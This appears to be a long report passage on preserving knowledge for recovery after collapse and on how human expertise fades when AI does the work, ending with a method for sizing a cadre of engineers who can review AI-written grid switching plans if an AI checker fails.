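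GitHub's Tech Tree has this weakness. Arctic World Archive's *The GitHub Tech Tree* quotes GitHub's explanation that the first version consists almost entirely of existing works, whose authors did not write them for unknown readers in the far future. GitHub calls it more a collection of resources than a guide. The vault also holds the full text of Wikipedia in five languages and a copy of Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions.

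*Long Now Partners with GitHub on Its Long-Term Archive Program* names the Manual for Civilization as the model for the Tech Tree. The Manual is a library of a few thousand books that the Long Now Foundation has been assembling at its bar in San Francisco, after asking its members and well-known thinkers what people would need to sustain or rebuild civilisation. It is much more selective than GitHub's snapshot, but a reader still has to decide which book to open first.

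Lewis Dartnell, a British scientist, took the opposite approach in *The Knowledge* (2014), a single book on how to rebuild after a catastrophe. He starts with a grace period when survivors live on what the dead left behind. He then covers farming, basic chemicals such as lime and soda, building materials and metals, medicine, power, transport and communication, roughly in the order in which each makes the next possible. He also looks for shortcuts, since people who already know that germs cause disease do not have to repeat the centuries of medicine before that discovery. He gives the scientific method a prominent place because readers will have to find out for themselves whatever he left out.

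Dartnell had to leave nearly everything out of *The Knowledge*. Someone with only this book would learn that steel needs a certain amount of carbon, but would spoil many batches while learning to judge it. A copy of Wikipedia would give more of the details, so an archive should probably contain both, with a book like Dartnell's as the overview. Thousands of people bought *The Knowledge*, so copies are already in homes and libraries all over the English-speaking world, an advantage Dartnell may not have planned.

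### How nuclear agencies keep the memory of a waste site

The most thorough work on passing knowledge to strangers comes from nuclear waste agencies. They design deep repositories to stay safe for hundreds of thousands of years without anyone looking after them. But people might drill into one by accident or want to open it for good reasons, and either way they should know what is down there.

Hiding a site and hoping that everyone forgets it has already failed at Hanford, where the United States made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Between 1945 and 1975, workers buried waste there in a place that seemed remote, and left it unmarked to avoid attracting attention. Others later dug into it while excavating for a different purpose. Poor records also cost money. In a survey for the NEA, all 11 respondents who had worked on dismantling nuclear facilities gave examples of lost records. One project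 spent over a quarter of its time reconstructing a minimum of critical information.

From 2011 to 2018, the NEA's working group listed 35 ways to preserve records, knowledge and memory, and advised every country to combine several. The group calls this a dual-track strategy. On one track, each generation passes the information to the next through archives, schools, land-use rules and regular inspections. This lets people translate and update the information, but it can be lost if one generation neglects it. On the other track, today's engineers address readers in the far future directly, with stone markers and time capsules. These work even if no institution survives, though several experts told the group that trying to choose the right message for those readers now was rather utopian. Some methods use both tracks, such as a time capsule that people open and reseal at regular intervals.

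The NEA also worries that an archive can hold so much that people can't find what they need. A repository produces more than 10,000 records in its lifetime. The agency proposes adding two smaller collections. One is a key information file of about 40 pages for readers without special knowledge, with many copies in places such as town halls and libraries. The other is a set of essential records, the original documents that specialists would need to judge the repository's safety for themselves. Each refers to the other. Andra has added a still shorter layer at the Manche site. *Les 4 piliers du programme Mémoire* (2022) lists a single sheet printed on both sides, a 40-page file and the detailed collection of about 11,000 documents.

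Experts choose the essential records by asking how relevant each one is and how much effort it would take to recreate if lost. *Passive Digital Preservation on Paper in Practice* (Joguin and Dumont, 2022) proposes including everything that readers must have, plus anything they should have that would take extremely high effort to recreate.

This rule suits a recovery archive very well. The archive should give priority to short facts that took a long time or many lives to discover, such as the safe dose of a medicine, which crops resist which diseases, and which metals make people ill. A safe dose takes one line to write down, but without that line people would have to find it by trial and error on patients. A table of square roots is useful but has lower priority, because someone with enough time can calculate it again.

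However, readers would have to learn a trade from a recovery archive, while readers of a waste site's records mainly have to understand that something dangerous is buried there and where to read more. The NEA observes that skills pass on more easily when somebody explains and demonstrates them. It discusses a method called knowledge mothballing, in which experts condense what they know to the minimum from which others could rebuild it, and teachers preserve some of it through regular courses. So far the proposal covers only about 100 years.

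Even the short file may not stay useful. About 20 experts from the NEA's group on archiving and awareness discussed it at a workshop in June 2026. Holtorf (2026), in *Futures Workshop on Nuclear Waste*, reports that one of them thought a key information file written today would be entirely meaningless by the time a repository closes, in 100 years or more. This participant thought the benefit came from what people learned while writing it. That is a good argument for rewriting the file every few decades, but this only works while there are institutions to do it.

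### Trials with people who had not seen the records

France's nuclear safety authority asked whether Andra's Manche records would be good enough for 300 years of oversight, so Andra tested them in September 2012. It invited foreign waste experts, retired staff, campaigners and local representatives to imagine they were living in 2262 and use the archive to answer practical questions, such as where mercury in the neighbourhood might have come from or how to repair the cover over the waste. For each question, they had up to two hours to search scans of documents that filled more than 60 metres of archive boxes.

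Dumont and Martin report that the participants relied most on the short summary volume and less on the search guides Andra had prepared. People using the same keywords sometimes found different documents. Participants who knew little about the nuclear industry never opened the safety report, because they did not know how important it was. Participants also sometimes failed to find information that was there. They spoke the right language and had computers, and some were experts in nuclear waste, so real readers in 2262 would probably do worse.

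A second French trial tested whether someone unfamiliar with the storage method could recover digital data from paper. The company Eupalia developed a way to print a computer file as dense square barcodes, with plain-language instructions for writing a program to read them. In 2020 an engineer at Andra who had never heard of the method received a 15-page document and was asked to make something of it. A second-year student did the programming under the engineer's supervision, and they restored the whole file in about two weeks.

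They could have finished sooner, but at one point they succeeded without realising it because the instructions did not describe clearly enough what they should have at the end. Instructions for strangers need to describe the end result clearly, whether it is a file or a bar of soap.

Andra then printed a database of 1.5 million waste records on 464 pages, where readable text would have taken about a million pages. This time Eupalia's own software did the decoding, so the larger test does not show whether strangers could do it. Joguin, who co-wrote the account, works for Eupalia. The method also needs a scanner and a computer, though any kind will do, so it could not be used in the first years of a recovery from scratch.

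In both trials people retrieved information, but there seems to be no published trial in which people built a working technology using only one of these archives. The closest example is perhaps *The Toaster Project* (2011), in which the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make an electric toaster from raw materials. Modern metallurgy books were little use to him because they describe industrial plants, and he got more help from a sixteenth-century treatise. He took several shortcuts with modern equipment, including smelting iron in a microwave oven, and the toaster burned out within seconds of being plugged into the mains. An attempt by one man with no training in metallurgy shows little about what a determined town could do. But his trouble with the textbooks suggests that an archive of existing works may be little help to people who don't have the industrial equipment those works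 assume.

A proper trial would not cost much. A foundation could give ten people hand tools, scrap and a copy of the Tech Tree or *The Knowledge*, and ask them to build a small generator or a clean water supply.

### A language model on a laptop

Many of the difficulties in Andra's trial came from searching, and language models are good at answering questions. A model with published weights can run on a laptop without an internet connection. One with 8 billion weights, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 4 gigabytes, and a single reel of GitHub's film could hold many copies. Unlike a book, a model would let a survivor describe a sick goat or a smoking furnace in everyday words, in almost any major language, and ask follow-up questions.

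The same 4 gigabytes could instead hold the exact plain text of about 4,000 long books. A model this small retains only part of its training text and fills the gaps with plausible inventions. A wrong answer about how much bleach makes a barrel of well water safe to drink may sound just as confident as a right one. Today the user could look it up, but after a collapse the model may be the only reference in the village, and the user would have no way to check the answer except by drinking the water.

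The equipment is an even bigger weakness. Laptops need electricity, and survivors could not make new chips for a very long time. Flash memory gradually loses its data when left without power. The model's weights could be stored on something more durable, but survivors would still need a computer with several gigabytes of memory to run the model. On paper, the weights would also fill roughly 77,000 sheets at the density of Andra's barcodes, and someone would have to decode them.

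It would therefore make sense to store a model with the books and use it to find the right page. The model could help most in the first years after a collapse, since some laptops would still work and a few solar panels could power them. People could use that time to ask it everything they could think of, test the answers and copy the ones that worked onto paper.

### Would an archive make the difference?

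An archive speeds up recovery only if people are short of information. They may be shorter of other people, of skills or of materials.

In *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* (2015), the philosopher Nick Beckstead concluded that refuges would matter in only a narrow range of disasters. A refuge is a shelter with supplies and people who could help to rebuild. It matters only if the disaster is so bad that the people outside cannot recover by themselves, yet mild enough for those inside to survive. Submarines, existing bunkers and remote communities already give some of the same protection. Similarly, an archive helps only if somebody is alive to read it and the ordinary libraries nearby are gone or useless.

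Luisa Rodriguez asked in a 2020 essay how likely it was that a collapse of civilisation would lead directly to human extinction. In her worst case, 99.99 percent of people die, leaving about 800,000. She still thought extinction very unlikely, because the survivors would have large stocks of food and goods per person, giving them time to learn to farm and fish again. However, her essay is about survival, and people can survive as farmers for thousands of years without rebuilding a power grid.

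William MacAskill, another philosopher, argues in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that survivors would probably rebuild industry too. They would have advantages that the first industrial societies lacked, including better crops, machines to take apart and copy, and the books in the world's libraries. His main worry is that the first industrial revolution ran on coal that was easy to reach, and people have already burned much of it. An archive could not restore that coal, but it could describe other ways to get heat, such as charcoal.

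If MacAskill is right about the libraries, one more copy of a chemistry textbook in an Arctic mountain adds very little. The TEA laser case also suggests this, since the people who struggled with the laser had plenty of documents. An archive is most useful for knowledge that libraries lack. GitHub notes that much knowledge now exists only on hard drives and tapes that fail within decades. Companies keep many manufacturing processes secret, so public libraries never receive them. Few libraries have a book that explains, step by step, how to build a generator from scrap.

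The optimistic arguments also assume that survivors would have roughly the skills people have today. Suppose 10,000 people can repair large transformers, and a disaster kills 99 percent of the population at random. About 100 of them would survive, enough to teach others. But if AI had been doing the repairs for a generation and only 200 people still knew how, about two would survive. They might live on different continents and might not have worked on a transformer for years.

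## How fast unused expertise fades

A group can lose a skill because its members forget it through disuse, because they leave, or because their replacements never learn it. A water company whose AI has run the pumps for ten years has probably lost skills in all three ways, and each needs a different remedy. A refresher course may be enough for an operator who has become rusty. When an operator retires, the company has to find or train another. A newcomer who has only ever watched the AI needs the full original training, from somebody who still knows the work.

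### When people stop practising

The simplest case is someone who learns a task and then stops doing it altogether. *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, a 1998 paper by Winfred Arthur and colleagues, combined 189 results from 53 articles. It expressed the loss of skill in standard deviations, a measure of how much people in a group normally differ. The loss was practically zero immediately after training and 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. If scores follow a bell curve, a person of average skill had dropped to about the 8th percentile of newly trained people.

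Physical tasks held up better than mental ones, and tasks that reward speed held up better than tasks that demand accuracy. This is a problem for a reserve, because checking an AI's switching plan is mental work that depends on accuracy. *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a separate meta-analysis (a statistical combination of earlier studies), also found greater losses after longer disuse and on mentally demanding tasks. Losses were also greater on tasks with a definite beginning and end, called closed-loop tasks, which include working through a checklist and many emergency procedures.

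These results are hard to convert into the share of an ability that survives. A drop of 1.4 standard deviations could mean losing a tenth of an ability or most of it, depending on how widely people's scores vary. Arthur and colleagues also measured from the end of training, whereas the first members of a cadre would have done the job for decades. According to *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), earlier reviews drew on a modest number of studies, most of which covered short periods. The 2025 review gathers 1,344 results from 457 reports, but only for procedural skills with a physical component, so it is more relevant to the crew that closes the breakers than to the engineer who checks the schedule.

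### Pilots who fly with automation

Airline pilots in automated cockpits still fly, but they stop doing parts of the job. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator with different amounts of automation switched on. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours.

Most of the 16 pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which control movements to make) switched off, so most had kept these skills with little practice.

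The pilots had more trouble with the mental work. None of them practised navigating without the flight computer. When they had to do it, only one completed the arrival, the approach and the aborted landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the warning system and made some instruments fail. The pilots nearly always noticed something was wrong, but many did not work out what. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 of the 16 followed the readings until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times. Pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training did no better than the rest.

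Casner and colleagues started from a 1971 experiment that had found the same split. Pilots who trained to proficiency and then stopped flying for four months kept their hand-eye skills, but their mental skills deteriorated significantly. In the 2014 tests, pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their navigation skills if they keep following the route while the computer navigates.

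However, nobody had tested these 16 pilots on the same tasks before they got used to automation, so the results show which skills were weak but not how much the pilots had lost or how quickly. Gan and Gan cite a larger test of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, in which recent practice predicted the quality of a manual approach better than total flying experience did. Recent practice may therefore protect a pilot's skills more than a long career does, although the result may partly reflect keener pilots practising more.

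### Doctors who look for polyps with AI

Most of the worry about AI and deskilling in medicine comes from one study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Their adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI polyp detector in late 2021. The detector then came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the detector was introduced with 648 examinations done without AI in the three months after, excluding each centre's first 100 examinations after the change. The same 19 doctors performed all the examinations, and each had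 done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors' adenoma detection rate had fallen by about a fifth in three months. At that pace, less than 40 percent of it would be left after a year. But the doctors probably had not forgotten how to recognize adenomas, because they had an average of 27 years' experience and still did nearly half of their examinations without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that they came to rely on the AI and were less focused and motivated without it. If so, a reminder may be enough to restore their performance, without the retraining that forgetting would require.

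Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations nearly doubled. Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of examinations, a lower rate than before they had the AI. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but it suggests that workload or a different mix of patients explains part of the drop. Detection also fell most at the centres that had started highest, perhaps because they had just had a few unusually good months. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also cautioned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

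A later Norwegian trial found no deskilling. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 29.7 percent of examinations before the AI, 31.5 percent with it and 30.0 percent after its removal. For the six experienced doctors, the share fell from 28.3 percent before the AI to 27.2 percent after its removal, a difference that could easily be chance.

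The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Among the experienced Norwegian doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were somewhere between 24 percent lower and 12 percent higher than before. In the Polish study, the range was 11 to 47 percent lower. A modest loss would fit both ranges, although the studies counted different things. The Norwegian trial is weak evidence about the seven less experienced doctors, because three of them did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

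There is little other evidence. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. Neither colonoscopy study covers doctors who have let an AI do all the looking for years, which is the situation a reserve must be designed for.

### People who never learned

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software developers to complete two small tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, or about 15 percentage points, though Shen and Tamkin report 17. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks.

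The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to supervise an AI. Developers without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. How people used the AI also seemed to matter. Four developers who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. But the developers chose their own approach, so the better learners may have just been more curious.

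These developers had never known Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. The experiment lasted about an hour, so it cannot show whether someone who learns a whole profession this way catches up later. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) looks at longer-term practice and finds that newer cohorts practise in a different style, consistent with AI help, but it does not establish that AI is the cause.

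Using AI does not always harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. A basic GPT-4 tutor raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent, but in a later exam without the tutor they scored 17 percent lower than students who had never used it. A version that gave hints but not answers removed the harm. In another trial, with 968 participants, people practised sympathetic conversation while an AI judged and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation on most measures. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with an AI polyp detector did better colonoscopies afterwards, but the study included only six doctors. Learners seem to do well when they still have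 to do the work and the AI comments on it.

### Organisations that forget

In *Learning and Forgetting* (2000), the economist Lanier Benkard used Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner, to estimate how fast a whole factory loses what it has learned. Workers usually need fewer hours per aircraft as they build more, but at Lockheed the hours rose again after production slowed. Benkard estimated that the company's stock of experience shrank by about 4 percent a month, which leaves 61 percent after a year without new production.

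The remaining 61 percent is a share of accumulated experience, and performance falls by less than experience does. By a traditional rule of thumb in aircraft building, doubling experience cuts the labour for each aircraft by a fifth, so losing 39 percent of experience raises the labour by about 17 percent. The estimate comes from labour hours, not from tests of individual workers, so it combines the effects of fading skills with those of layoffs, transfers and people quitting. Building aircraft is also collective work, and a crew can get worse because its members no longer know each other's habits.

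A cadre should measure departures and skill loss separately because they need different remedies. Suppose a grid company has 100 engineers who can check an AI's schedule. In one year ten of them leave, and the others lose a tenth of their skill. The company keeps 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 percent, of its capability. A second company loses nobody, but its engineers lose 19 percent of their skill, so it also keeps 81 percent. The second company can send everyone on a refresher course, while the first must also find ten new people and train them from the beginning. If the first company hires ten graduates who learn the job by watching the AI, it will have 100 engineers again but little more capability than before it hired them.

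AI may also raise turnover. In the theoretical model in *Managing the Human Fallback*, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) assume that workers value jobs that build their skills. Under that assumption, a worker who can change jobs has a reason to leave an employer who gives most of the work to AI.

### The enrichment-paradox model

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, put learning, forgetting and reliance on AI into one model. The main equation is:

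dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

H is human capability, from 0 for none to 1 for full competence, and dH/dt is how fast it changes over time, t. D is the share of tasks that people delegate to AI. α is how fast people learn and β how fast they forget. ε is a small allowance for relearning from nothing, which Park and colleagues normally set at 0.01.

The first half of the equation describes learning, which comes only from the tasks people still do themselves (1 − D). People learn faster the more they already know (H + ε), and more slowly as they approach full competence (1 − H). The second half describes forgetting, which increases with delegation. Starting again from the bottom is much harder in Park and colleagues' equation than in Catalini and colleagues', where people with no experience gain it as fast as anyone else.

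A second equation describes how people come to delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability on the same scale as H, so people delegate more when the AI is better than they are. γ is how strongly they respond to that gap. D̄ is the average delegation in the population, and δ is the social pressure to follow it. (Catalini and colleagues use γ and δ for other things.)

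Park and colleagues simulated 100 people for 200 steps with different values of K. People kept a capability above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but ended with 0.59 when K was 0.85 and 0.16 when K was 0.90. Capability fell most steeply when K was around 0.85, which Park and colleagues call a critical threshold.

This threshold deserves little weight. The equations have a turning point only at K = 1, and the lower figure appears when Park and colleagues add random variation. Each simulated person also starts with a capability of about 0.80 and delegates more when the AI is better than they are, so the starting value probably helps explain why the threshold is slightly above 0.80. To measure K for real systems, Park and colleagues divide an AI's scores on exams and coding tests by those of human experts. This puts GPT-4 at 0.86 in March 2023 and GPT-4.1 at 0.96 in April 2025, but they accept that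 such tests may overstate what an AI can do at work. They also describe the threshold as an untested hypothesis.

In the model's best-known policy result, people who do 20 percent of their work without AI end with 92 percent more capability than people who have no required practice. With K at 0.90, people with no required practice end at 0.159, while those who do a fifth of their work unaided still fall from about 0.80 to 0.305, a loss of roughly three-fifths. Even 40 percent unaided work leaves people at 0.528, barely above the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. AI failures also preserve capability, because they force people to practise. With no failures capability ends at 0.127, and with the AI unavailable a quarter of the time it ends at 0.346.

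Some of these results also include turnover. The simulation of AI failures replaces 2 percent of the people at each step with newcomers who have the current average capability, so each generation starts lower than the last. Park and colleagues report that giving newcomers a fixed starting level slows the decline but does not prevent it.

The forgetting rates in the model come from four kinds of study:

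| Field | Loss that the model assumes | Forgetting rate, β | What the original study compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 17 percent over 4 sessions | 0.047 per session | Students who had practised with AI and students who had not |
| Colonoscopy | 21 percent over 12 weeks | 0.020 per week | Detection before and after AI, by doctors who still did much of their work unaided |
| Finding one's way | 30 percent over 36 months | 0.010 per month | Use of satellite navigation and spatial memory, which were correlated |
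| Aviation | 38 percent over 240 months | 0.002 per month | Apparently nothing earlier, since 38 percent matches the 6 of 16 pilots who flew the wrong heading |

The mathematics students' result reflects a failure to learn rather than forgetting. The pilots took only one test, but the model treats their failures as a decline over 20 years. Park and colleagues observe that the rates differ by a factor of about 25, but that compares a rate per session with a rate per month. Per month, the colonoscopy rate alone is about 43 times the aviation rate. None of these numbers should be used in planning a cadre.

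### Would recovery take centuries?

Park and colleagues claim that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. Capability grows at a rate of only αε at the equation's starting point, where H and D are both zero, so they give the time needed as roughly 1/(αε). With the values in their simulations, α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, that is 2,000 units of time.

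But growth does not stay that slow. Once people have learned a little, H + ε is larger and they learn faster. With D at zero, the exact solution for the time from no capability to a level h is:

t = ln[(h + ε) / (ε(1 − h))] / (α(1 + ε))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. For h = 0.5, the time is about 4.6/α when ε is 0.01 and 2.3/α when ε is 0.1. Park and colleagues use three different values of α in different parts of the paper:

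| α and where it comes from | Time to 0.5 if ε = 0.01 | Time to 0.5 if ε = 0.1 | 1/(αε) if ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, used to estimate forgetting | 4.6 | 2.3 | 100 |
| 0.05, used in the simulations | 92 | 45 | 2,000 |
| 0.013, fitted to school test scores | 352 | 174 | 7,700 |

The exact times are about 22 times shorter than 1/(αε). Park and colleagues' own sensitivity analysis gives a recovery time of 77.8 for ε = 0.01, much closer to the exact 92 than to the formula's 2,000. Recovery also depends far more on α than on ε. Cutting ε tenfold, to 0.001, raises the time only to 6.9/α, while cutting α tenfold makes it ten times as long.

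Park and colleagues do not specify the unit of time. Ninety-two units is less than two years if the unit is a week, but longer than most people live if it is a year. Taken literally for colonoscopy, α = 1.0 per week would mean that people with no skill could become half competent in about five weeks.

Only the school scores indicate what the equation's unit of time is. They come from PISA, the OECD's mathematics test for 15-year-olds. Park and colleagues fitted the main equation to 102 results from 15 countries, using internet adoption for D. At 2022 levels of internet use, the fitted equation gives a drop of about 1.5 points per unit of time. The OECD average fell from 500 in 2003 to 472 in 2022, or about 1.5 points a year, so the unit is probably a year. If so, recovery to half of full competence would take about 350 years, which may be what Park and colleagues mean by "centuries".

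This cannot be right, because the average student who took the test in 2003 had started with no mathematics and reached a capability of 0.64 on the model's scale after roughly ten years of school. For the equation to match that, α has to be about 0.3 to 0.5 a year, depending on ε, and recovery to 0.5 then takes eight or nine years. The fitted value of 0.013 describes how slowly national averages drift, not how fast a person can learn.

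PISA scores can show whether each new group of 15-year-olds knows less mathematics than the one before, but not whether students forget what they learned, because each test has new students. The scores also cannot show recovery from near zero, because the OECD average stayed between 0.60 and 0.64. The series ends in 2022, before AI chatbots were common in schools, and Park and colleagues concede that the pandemic, new curricula and changing populations may also have lowered scores.

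The model's close fit is also less impressive than it looks, because Park and colleagues apparently leave some of its parameters out of their count. They count three, with which the model explains 94.6 percent of the variation, and prefer it to simpler models with 16 or 30. But their equation also requires a starting score for each of the 15 countries. If those were counted, the model would lose its advantage by the statistical criterion they use.

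Only the part of the irreversibility claim about delegation holds up. If D stays at 1, the learning half of the equation is zero and people never recover, however good their teachers are. They have little reason to take work back while the AI is better at it. An interruption forces D to zero and learning starts, but eight years of relearning would be too slow for a grid that needs manual crews within four hours.

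Park and colleagues recommend keeping ε above about 0.10 with training programmes, documentation and apprenticeships. In practice this means the teachers and records that a knowledge reserve stores. Raising ε from 0.01 to 0.1 halves the recovery time, and good teachers would probably raise α as well, since they help at every stage, not only at the beginning. ε is constant in the model, but a real organisation can lose much of it in a single year if its last experienced engineers retire before anyone has learned from them.

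## Working out how large the cadre must be

Relearning can take years, so an organisation has to maintain enough skill in advance. Gan and Gan show how to calculate how much skill it needs to catch errors when its automated checker fails.

Suppose one AI writes a regional grid's switching plans and a second AI checks them for faults. If the checking AI fails while the planning AI keeps working, engineers have to review the plans themselves. The grid company needs to know how skilled those engineers must be, how much extra skill it should hold to cover what will be lost before new people are ready, and how many people that takes.

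### From a detection target to a required capability

The company first chooses a detection rate, the share of faulty plans that its engineers must catch. It also chooses a false-alarm rate, the share of sound plans that they may wrongly reject. It needs both because an engineer could catch every faulty plan by rejecting all plans, including the sound ones.

An engineer who reads a plan forms some impression of how suspicious it looks. Some sound plans look odd and some faulty ones look normal, but on average the faulty ones look worse. The sensitivity index, written d' and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. At a d' of zero the engineer cannot tell faulty plans from sound ones. The company can calculate it from test results:

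d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. To keep false alarms at 5 percent, the engineers should reject only plans that look at least 1.645 standard deviations worse than the average sound plan. To catch 90 percent of the faulty plans, the average faulty plan must look another 1.282 standard deviations worse than this cutoff. The two distances add up to a d' of 2.926, allowing for rounding.

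Gan and Gan measure capability by the square of d' because the squares add up when sources of evidence are independent. Adding a second, independent opinion as good as an engineer's own doubles the square but raises d' by only about 41 percent. The company then subtracts the capability people would have without any training for the task. Gan and Gan set this baseline at 0.25 in their illustration, enough to catch about 13 percent of faulty plans. The company would also subtract the evidence from any other checker that still worked. With no other checker, the required capability is 2.926² − 0.25, or 8.31.

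The same formula gives the requirement for other targets:

| Faulty plans the engineers must catch | Capability needed with 5 percent false alarms | Capability needed with 20 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.46 | 0.46 |
| 75 percent | 5.13 | 2.05 |
| 90 percent | 8.31 | 4.26 |
| 99 percent | 15.5 | 9.8 |

Raising the target from 90 to 99 percent nearly doubles the capability the company needs. Tolerating 20 percent false alarms instead of 5 roughly halves it, but delays more sound plans. If the planning AI produces 1,000 plans a week and ten are faulty, engineers who meet the 90 percent target catch nine at either false-alarm rate. They also hold up about 50 sound plans at 5 percent and about 200 at 20 percent. Somebody has to look at those plans again, postpone the work or do it in a simpler way, so a company that has already decided which work can wait can manage with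 a less capable cadre. Gan and Gan treat suspending the service as the extreme case, in which the engineers hold everything back.

### How much extra to hold while new people train

Suppose the engineers' survival rate is 90 percent a year and the lead time for new ones is four years. A company with a capability of exactly 8.31 on the day the checker fails will have 7.48 after one year, 6.73 after two and 6.06 after three. By then its engineers will catch only about 81 percent of the faulty plans, even if the company began training replacements on the first day.

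With q for the survival rate and L for the lead time, Gan and Gan's rule for staying above the target throughout is:

starting capability = required capability × q^−(L−1)

The exponent is L − 1 because the company has to meet its target at the start and after one, two and three years, and its capability shrinks three times over that span. The new people begin to count after four years. In Gan and Gan's example, the multiplier is therefore 1/0.9³, or 1.372, which gives the 37 percent margin and means the company needs a starting capability of about 11.4.

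Engineers that capable would catch about 96 percent of the faulty plans on the first day. A company that wants them to catch at least 90 percent throughout the interruption should therefore set the pass mark for its tests at 96 percent.

The rule assumes an interruption that lasts until the new people are ready. A company that prepares only for a 90-day interruption would lose less than 3 percent of its capability in that time, so it needs hardly any buffer. The buffer is for long interruptions, such as a permanent loss of access or a fault that takes years to explain. Reviewing plans by hand may well restore the engineers' skills, which would also lower the requirement. But overworked engineers may resign, which would raise it.

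A company can use Gan and Gan's rule without estimating how likely an interruption is. This is a practical advantage because few companies have had enough long interruptions to make that estimate.

### From capability to people

Gan and Gan warn against treating capability as a headcount. Ten reviewers who all overlook the same fault are no better at finding it than one. But a grid company has to hire people, so it needs some way to convert capability into a number of engineers. The simplest is to count only engineers who pass the detection test and use that count as the measure of capability. The survival rate is then the share of qualified engineers who still work there and still pass the test a year later.

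Suppose a company needs eight qualified engineers on duty around the clock. Covering each post takes about five people, allowing for weekends, holidays and illness, so the company needs 40. With a survival rate of 90 percent and a lead time of four years, it must have 40 × 1.372, or about 55 people, when an interruption begins.

*Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), a study by the American research organisation RAND, gives a rough guide to the cost of a cadre. It puts the cost of 3,000 person-years of submarine design work at about $600 million, or $200,000 per person-year, in 2006 dollars and including overheads. Grid engineers may cost more or less than that.

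| | 90 percent survival, four-year lead time | 80 percent survival, four-year lead time | 90 percent survival, two-year lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.372 | 1.953 | 1.111 |
| Qualified engineers at the start | 55 | 79 | 45 |
| Their yearly cost | $11.0 million | $15.8 million | $9.0 million |
| Newly qualified engineers needed each year | 6 | 16 | 5 |
| Trainees at any time | 24 | 64 | 10 |

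The last two rows assume that the company wants to keep its numbers steady, no trainees drop out and all losses are departures.

Trainees add a lot to the yearly cost. If they cost as much as qualified engineers, the yearly totals are about $16 million, $29 million and $11 million. If a company loses 20 percent of its engineers a year and extra spending would cut that to 10 percent, it could therefore more than double what it spends on each of 55 engineers and still save money. Shortening the training from four years to two saves about $5 million a year.

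Trainees can also replace part of the buffer. If the company has 40 qualified engineers, loses four each year and has four trainees qualify each year, it stays at 40 throughout the interruption without any spare engineers. Gan and Gan allow a company to count these trainees if it committed to training them before the interruption began.

However, the training may stop when the interruption starts. The best teachers are probably the engineers the company now needs in the control room, and the training simulator may run on the AI that has just failed. A cautious company could count only the trainees closest to finishing. It needs 51 engineers at the start if it counts the four who will qualify within a year, and 46 if it also counts the next four. A company that expects an interruption to stop all its training needs the full 55.

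### Measuring the quantities

Natural faults are usually too rare for a test, so the company can plant known faults in plans it has otherwise verified. The engineers must not have seen the plans before, and someone independent must determine which ones are faulty. The plans should resemble the work the engineers would face in an interruption. If the checking AI is most likely to fail when the grid is in an unusual state, a test made of ordinary plans will make the engineers look better prepared than they are. Even then, a test with planted faults measures only how well people find the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

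Suppose that without the AI, the engineers catch 50 of 100 faulty plans and wrongly reject 5 of 100 sound ones. Their d' is 1.645 and its square is 2.71, so subtracting the baseline leaves a capability of 2.46. They would need about 3.4 times that capability to catch 90 of the faulty plans while still wrongly rejecting only 5 of the sound ones.

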